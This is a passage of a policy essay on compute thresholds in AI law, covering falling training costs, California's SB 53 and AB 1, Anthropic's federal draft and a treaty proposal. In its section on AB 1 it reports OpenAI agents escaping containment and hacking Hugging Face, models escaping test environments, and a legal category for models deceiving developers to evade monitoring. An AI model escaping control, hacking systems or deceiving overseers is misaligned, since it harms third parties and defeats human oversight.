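Even with these reservations, the disclosure seriously weakens premise 3 at the usual American threshold. Anthropic, a leading developer, advanced the frontier with training runs that fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. The law would still cover Anthropic if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but it would not cover an equally efficient firm that had trained none.

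### How quickly a capability gets cheaper

A capability that first appears above the threshold won't stay there, because later developers can reach it with less compute. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, then

compute needed after t years = compute needed at first / r^t

If the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in 1 / log10(r) years. At the often-quoted rate of threefold a year, a capability first reached with 10^26 operations would need 10^25 after about 2.1 years and 10^24 after about 4.2.

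The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Other estimates are similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold, also from 2024. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a 2025 guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a second study that found about threefold.

Work on newer models mostly gives higher figures. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives about sixfold. Epoch AI's best guess after reviewing the evidence is tenfold, including improvements after pre-training, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

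*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an estimate that is higher still. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also employs Barnett and is deeply worried about advanced AI. The paper measures how fast later developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached, which is the right rate for a threshold because it includes copying and distillation. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with the least compute to date. The compute required falls sixteenfold a year on the median line and about sixtyfold a year on a weighted average. The paper's forecast for the following year was a twentyfold fall, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to two-hundredfold.

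| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Years from 10^26 to 10^25 | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of several ranges | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 20-fold | MIRI's forecast | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted average | 0.6 | 1.1 |

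These estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls are fragile, because developers rarely publish their compute and researchers have few models to compare. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair would imply a fall of more than 200 million-fold in a year, which is implausible. In MIRI's data, the estimated rate was about twofold at one level of capability and nearly 30,000-fold at another.

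A commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depended largely on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Without them, the average dropped to 44-fold and the median stayed at sixteenfold, and the commenter withdrew the objection. The commenter still distrusted the method, but agreed that threefold was too low for catching up and forecast a fall of roughly thirteenfold over the next year. Roughly tenfold seems a sensible working figure, though not a precise one.

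The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. One was the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In small experiments, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 operations and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10^25.

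If most progress is of this kind, developers with small budgets benefit less from it, and the compute needed for a capability may take longer to fall from 10^25 to 10^24 operations than it took to fall from 10^26 to 10^25. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, far below the training compute of any model a threshold would cover. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data.

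Falling chip prices add to the effect. If chip rental prices fall in line with the 49 percent yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar, a capability that first cost $140 million would cost about $7 million after two years at the threefold rate, or about $630,000 at the tenfold rate. All the rates come from general tests, so the cost of a dangerous skill such as designing a pathogen could fall faster or more slowly.

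### Following the capability or staying narrow

A regulator who knows that a capability is dangerous can lower the threshold as the compute needed for it falls. Suppose the capability first appears in a training run of 10^26 operations at the end of 2026, and the compute it needs falls tenfold a year. The threshold would have to be 10^25 by the end of 2027, 10^24 by the end of 2028, and 10^23 by the end of 2029. More than 200 known models had already passed 10^23 by mid-2024.

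Each time the threshold is lowered, it covers smaller organisations, and the monitoring that supports it covers even smaller jobs. Seferis and Fist suggested that providers start sorting jobs at a hundredth of the legal threshold, to catch training runs that have been split up. With a threshold of 10^24, sorting would start at 10^22 operations, which a customer could perform with three or four H100s in 90 days for about $14,000. Many customers at that level would be ordinary research groups.

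The regulator can instead leave the threshold at 10^26 and continue to monitor only the largest developers. But a growing number of other developers could then build a model with the same dangerous capability without reporting anything, so the monitoring would gradually stop serving its purpose.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that even if the compute needed for a given capability falls only threefold a year, a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors who want to detect the same capability therefore have to monitor a growing share of the world's computing power, or start with a large share of it. Barnett argues that governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

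Barnett's plan is much stricter than any existing law. It would prohibit training above a threshold and verify that rival countries complied, so it can tolerate fewer missed models than a law that only requires reports. But the plan would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, to slow the fall in the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. This matters for privacy because governments might enforce the restrictions by tracking AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work.

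Barnett wants the restrictions to be narrow and notes that relatively few people can advance the frontier. Even so, the state would be monitoring what scientists think about in order to keep the compute threshold high. That hardly seems like a gain for privacy, even if it affects fewer people than checking every cloud customer's account.

### Whether the frontier gives warning

Defenders of a high threshold have a good partial answer, which is that the best-resourced developers usually reach a new capability first, so a government that watches them will learn of each new danger before it spreads. The government can then prepare without having to lower the threshold as the capability takes less compute to develop.

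Developers who are behind can catch up by building on what the leaders have done. Distillation needs a stronger model as a teacher, and Epoch AI notes that it doesn't let a developer surpass the best existing models. A rival also benefits from knowing that something is possible. After OpenAI developed o1, one of the first reasoning models, DeepSeek came close to matching it within months and with less training compute.

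How much warning officials get depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. If it falls threefold a year, they would have about two years before a capability first reached at 10^26 operations became possible at 10^25. At tenfold they would have one year, and at sixtyfold less than seven months. A year is enough to fix many software flaws, but it may be too short to develop and stockpile a vaccine, or to make every company that sells synthetic DNA screen its orders. Nesov's guesses suggest that the warning can be short. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the methods that became available later in 2026 are about three times as efficient, a new model of the same strength would already need only 10^26.

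The warning also comes only if the first model to show the danger is above the threshold. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, five months before Grok-3 became the first model that outside estimates put above the American threshold of 10^26. So one of the largest recent changes in what AI can do came from models below that threshold. Anthropic's disclosure indicates that this happened again in 2026. In both cases a leading company came first, which is consistent with the reply, but a threshold for individual models would have missed the models involved.

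The reply therefore supports supervising leading companies as a whole more strongly than it supports watching their largest training runs. Specialised models are another exception, because a biology laboratory may reach a dangerous capability in its field before any general-purpose developer does.

Monitoring frontier developers also requires very little from cloud companies, because those developers can report on themselves. Reports from cloud companies would mainly help identify later developers, but a threshold high enough to exempt most customers will miss them once they can build the same capability with less compute.

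## Pressure to lower the threshold

Just over eleven months after SB 53 took effect, a California legislator proposed lowering its threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25. The fifth premise of the targeting argument is that the threshold stays fixed or moves only with the frontier. Frontier training runs had not shrunk, so the bill would make a change that the premise rules out. But the bill has not become law, and a lower threshold would not necessarily lead the state to observe new kinds of people.

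### California narrows its law and then reopens it

As it stood in July 2025, SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by rulemaking so that the law could keep up with the technology, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The bill no longer included that power by September, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists its removal among the changes that answered the bill's opponents. The Department of Technology would instead send yearly recommendations to the Legislature, which would not have to adopt them.

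Other amendments also weakened the bill. Legislators dropped the independent audits planned from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took companies' assessments of the risks from internal use out of public view. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that had caused harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

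The pressure changed direction in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. In September, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, said that Governor Newsom should have accepted the original draft.

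Two reports in November called for changes. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, recommended that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It treated the choice of which companies to cover as one the state still had to get right.

The state's own report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, went much further. According to the Governor of California's summary, the state should require independent testing throughout a model's development, expand incident reporting, and have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state should also be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. The summary justifies this by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments, and it gives no compute figure.

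Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the first serious attempt to change the threshold, on December 7, less than three weeks after the governor released the report. She did not wait for the review that legislators had set up to consider such changes. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions were due by January 1, 2027.

### Why the incident went unreported

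SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

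The Hugging Face incident was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but the law counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is hurt. A break-in at a software company doesn't normally injure anyone. It would count as a catastrophe under the text in AGORA only if it caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

That leaves deception, which doesn't require a victim. OpenAI was best placed to judge whether the agents had deceived it and whether this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. This may be why the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) calls it "unclear" whether the incident was reportable, although the state had said it wasn't.

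On the most natural reading, then, the incident was excluded because it did not meet the requirement of physical harm. The September 2025 amendments had narrowed the definition on this point. The model's size made no difference, since the same break-in by a model trained with 10^27 operations would also have gone unreported.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish drew a different lesson, blaming reliance on the 10^26 threshold. The threshold could have been another obstacle to reporting, because all four kinds of incident in SB 53 concern frontier models, and the law only encourages reports about smaller ones. But lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not, on its own, have made the loss of control reportable.

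The incident is therefore good evidence for widening the definition of incidents but weak evidence for lowering the compute threshold, and AB 1 would do both. Once an incident had persuaded legislators to reopen the law, they could also revise parts that had little to do with the failure.

### What AB 1 would change

| | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
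| Who has the heaviest duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers spending over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| Independent oversight | None required | State-assigned evaluators embedded in large developers |
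| Emergency orders | None | The Office of Emergency Services may issue them |

The Assembly's Speaker co-authored AB 1 and the state's Attorney General is formally sponsoring it, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that strongly endorses the bill. That support makes AB 1 a serious attempt to legislate, though it still has to pass both houses.

Changing the size condition matters about as much as changing the compute threshold. The new condition, annual spending on frontier research, reflects what a company does with AI more closely than total revenue does. A startup with $1 billion in funding and no sales escapes SB 53's heavier duties, but it would have them under AB 1 if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier research. A bank with $10 billion in revenue that trained a single model for $14 million would have only the basic duties under AB 1, because it would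 spend too little on research.

Some requirements would still apply to every frontier developer, however little it spends. A company that SB 53 does not cover, with a $14 million training run and a $40 million research budget, would come under the law for the first time. Having to report incidents within 24 hours would be a real burden for a company of that size.

For the firms that SB 53 already covers, the change in oversight has little to do with the compute threshold. The headline of Engadget's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) focuses on the embedded evaluators. An evaluator who works inside a company will learn much more about its staff and research than the state can from a quarterly summary. Emergency orders could also require a developer to disclose information relevant to an incident, which might include user records if users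 were involved.

A companion bill introduced on the same day, SB 27, could affect even more people without any change to the compute threshold. As Mowshowitz describes it, the bill would limit the share of a frontier company's computing power that goes to AI research and development. The regulator would receive a monthly report and could tighten the limits over time. Checking that share requires accounting for the rest of the company's computing, including what serves customers. Dean and Larsen's proposal for publishing how companies divide their compute faced the same difficulty, and its database included a record for every signed-in user.

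### Anthropic, Sacks and the size condition

Since June 2026, Anthropic has been asking the federal government for a threshold of 10^25 operations, with a much more generous exemption for small companies. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would cover only developers that train models above that threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered developers would test their models for catastrophic risks, hire independent evaluators and report incidents to a government agency.

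In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (Thubron, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying the bill represented the proposals in the framework. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translated those ideas into legislative language. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the statement and argues that Anthropic should have asked for much more.

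David Sacks made the opposite criticism of the draft. In a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St., he predicted that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups. At the end of November, he added that the costs could fall on smaller firms and independent developers. According to EconoTimes, he argued that richer laboratories could absorb these costs more easily and so gain an advantage over their rivals.

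The compute figure alone supports Sacks, since a startup can raise enough money for a 10^25 run in one funding round. But Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that the draft combines the figure with a $500 million revenue test. A startup with a $14 million training run and $20 million in sales would cross the compute threshold but fall far short of the revenue test. An independent developer would have no duties under the bill.

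Sacks's word "eventually" is harder to dismiss. If chip rental prices fall in line with recent improvements in performance per dollar, in three years a training run of 10^25 operations will cost about $4 million. The compute threshold would then exclude hardly any company that earns $500 million from AI and wants to train its own model, so the revenue test would be almost the only limit on which developers are covered. AI revenue has also been growing far faster than inflation, so adjusting the $500 million figure for inflation won't keep the covered group small. Even so, most people wouldn't call a firm with that much AI revenue a startup, and most technology companies don't train large models.

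The framework's wording could also support his argument. It covers firms that "develop AI models requiring more than" 10^25 operations, but doesn't say whether fine-tuning another company's model counts as developing one. If it does count, a software firm with large AI sales could be covered after spending a few thousand dollars on training. To prevent this, the bill would need an aggregation rule such as California's, under which only a developer's own compute can make it a frontier developer.

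Anthropic's proposal sets a compute threshold ten times lower than that of California's current law, SB 53, but it is narrower for the smallest firms. If a company with no revenue and a $400 million research budget trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, SB 53 would require it to report critical incidents and publish a notice with each new model, while Anthropic's proposal would impose no duties on it.

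Sacks's objection fits AB 1 better, because the California bill places basic duties on all frontier developers and has a much lower size condition. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration even for AB 1.

The size condition creates a problem for Anthropic too. If an efficient small company trains a dangerous model, its lack of revenue doesn't make the model any safer. Anthropic is the most prominent advocate of the 10^25 threshold in Washington, but it doesn't promise to keep the threshold there. It acknowledges that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense, and it wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

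Safety advocates also complained that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A competing federal bill, *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), also separates developers by size. It provides for licensed outside organisations to assess "very large" frontier developers.

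These size conditions make a lower compute threshold easier to enact, because most of the firms newly above it would have few or no duties. They also leave those firms with less protection against later changes. A firm below 10^26 today is outside the law whatever its revenue. If the threshold were 10^25 with a size condition, a later legislature could extend the law's duties to a firm between 10^25 and 10^26 by changing a dollar figure.

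### A draft treaty with far lower limits

Some proposals start far below 10^25. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would be legal but monitored. Governments would also track AI chips and supervise any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

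The treaty would affect more than a handful of companies. Sixteen H100s, which fit into two standard servers, would reach 10^22 operations in about 18 days at 40 percent utilisation, and renting them would cost roughly $14,000. By the estimates given earlier, the treaty would ban new models on the scale of Falcon 180B, which was released in 2023, and require monitoring for those like Llama 3 8B.

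The treaty's limits are so low because it is meant to stop everyone from building superintelligence, and a ban fails if even one developer gets around it. SB 53 is meant to give the state warning, and it can still do that if it misses some models. The treaty's limits also have to leave a margin for better training methods, since a later developer could train a more capable model with the same 10^24 operations.

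No government has adopted the treaty, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. They also didn't reach 10^24 by gradually lowering an existing threshold, so the draft is poor evidence that modest laws grow into strict ones. It does show that the appropriate threshold depends heavily on the goal. A legislature that first wanted warning and later wanted prevention would have a reason to cut its threshold a hundredfold at once. California legislators have already introduced SB 11, a bill for an outright moratorium, alongside AB 1.

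### Who can move or bypass the number

How firmly a threshold protects the people below it depends partly on who is allowed to change it.

| Instrument | Who can change the compute figure | Main restraint |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The Legislature | Needs a new statute |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | The Attorney General, through the definition of a large developer | Rulemaking procedure |
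| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | The Government Operations Agency | Minimum training costs fixed in the statute |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | The Secretary of Commerce | Consultation with other departments |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or the Council can object |

SB 1047 would have let the agency set the compute threshold for fine-tuned models, but it would have covered only those whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million (ETO AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). The agency could therefore have lowered the threshold as training methods improved without reaching a university group with a small budget. A minimum cost written into the statute is probably a better safeguard against gradual expansion than a fixed number of operations, since chips get cheaper every year.

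The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. The Commission does this by delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the law gives it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each have three months to object, which either can extend by three more. Either can also revoke the power. These are real checks, but a change takes effect if neither institution acts, whereas a California bill fails if legislators do nothing.

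The Commission's power to designate individual models below 10^25 may reduce the pressure to lower the general threshold. A designation affects one firm for stated reasons, whereas an agency without this power could reach a worrying small model only by lowering the threshold for everyone. The power seems to weaken premise 5, because a firm below the threshold can't be certain that it will stay exempt. However, the Commission has to apply the criteria listed in the Act, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

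Executive Order 14110 gave the people below its thresholds the least security. The Secretary of Commerce could update the technical conditions for reporting without asking Congress, and the proposed rule on cloud customers took the same approach. So the American instrument that most resembled surveillance also had the threshold that was easiest to change. A new president could also abolish it by revoking the order.

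### How slippery the slope is

Opponents of compute monitoring can accept that a threshold of 10^26 is harmless and still object that it will lead to a lower one. This slippery-slope argument is only as strong as its explanation of why the first threshold makes lower ones more likely. Showing that lower thresholds came afterwards is not enough, since the events that led to them might have done so without the first.

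The law professor Eugene Volokh describes several such connections in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). One is that an early step can make a later one cheaper. Voters might reject a city-wide camera system that records everyone if they think it is too expensive. Once the city has installed cameras for a more limited purpose, adding recording costs little, and some of the same voters will support it.

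A compute threshold could be lowered in the same way. An incident involving a model below the threshold would create demand for a lower one, and more such models will exist each year as training costs fall. By then the government would already have definitions, forms and an office that receives the reports, so extending the system would cost much less than building it did.

Bank reporting is the closest precedent. The US Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for cash reports in the early 1970s and has never raised it for inflation. The equivalent today would be roughly $80,000, so the duty has spread to transactions that are much smaller in real terms, without a vote. In March 2025 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network also used its existing powers to order a lower threshold of $200 for money-transfer and cheque-cashing businesses in 30 postal areas near the Mexican border. After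 lawsuits and complaints from the businesses, it raised the threshold to $1,000, still a tenth of the national one, when it renewed the order that September.

The California sequence fits this account only partly. SB 53 did make AB 1 easier to write, since the new bill amends existing definitions and uses the same state office. But the incident that led to AB 1 exposed a gap in the definition of harm, and the EU had adopted the 10^25 threshold two years earlier. Public alarm about AI agents in 2026 would probably have led to some bill even if SB 53 had never passed. A developer law may also reduce the demand for surveillance, because a government that receives reliable reports from developers has less reason to ask cloud companies about their customers.

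There has also been plenty of movement in the other direction. The federal order is no longer in force, the duties that SB 1047 would have placed on cloud companies never returned, and SB 53 got weaker before it passed. CSIS found that, as of June 2026, the most pro-regulatory state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Some people also want higher thresholds. Sacks's complaint implies a figure nearer 10^27, and a threshold tied to the frontier would rise automatically.

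Industry opposition is the strongest of these restraints, but it may be weakening. Mowshowitz quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who welcomed AB 1, though they were not speaking for their companies.

Limited agency capacity restrains some kinds of monitoring much more than others. California would have to find qualified evaluators for every large developer, which gives it a good reason to keep that group small. Receiving reports takes far fewer people. American banks and other businesses filed about 20.8 million reports of cash transactions in the 2023 fiscal year, and the Treasury could store them all without reading each one.

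The slippery-slope argument is stronger against reporting by cloud companies than against duties on developers, because lowering the threshold for reporting does more harm to privacy and meets less political resistance. A developer newly covered by a law has to write reports and pay lawyers, so it has reason to object. A cloud company that must report more of its customers mostly has to run the same search of its billing records with a lower threshold. The additional customers may never find out that officials have their records, in which case they can't campaign against the change.

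### More models or more people

Lowering a threshold can add models from firms the law already covers, or it can bring new people under observation. If AB 1 brings in the Claude models that Anthropic trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the state will learn more about Anthropic, which is already regulated.

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would bring in frontier developers that the current threshold misses, but also other companies. On Epoch AI's list from mid-2025, it would have raised the number of developers above the threshold from two to twelve. The ten added included OpenAI and Google, which any law on frontier AI is meant to cover. Combined with the average numbers of models per developer used earlier, Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2027 imply roughly 7 to 17 developers above the current threshold and 18 to 43 above the proposed one. The developers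 added by the lower threshold would by then mostly be smaller AI companies and large firms from other industries.

These organisations would still have millions of dollars to spend on a single training run, and they would be reporting on themselves. A further cut to 10^24 would add well-funded research institutes, and a cut to 10^23 would add university departments. The draft treaty's monitoring limit of 10^22 would also cover small research groups and individuals with about $14,000 to spend.

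Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would add a few dozen AI companies to a developer law, but it would extend cloud reporting much further. Under Seferis and Fist's method for finding split training runs, cloud providers would have to sort customers' jobs of 10^23 operations or more. A job that size costs about $140,000 in rented computing, so providers would be examining the work of university laboratories.
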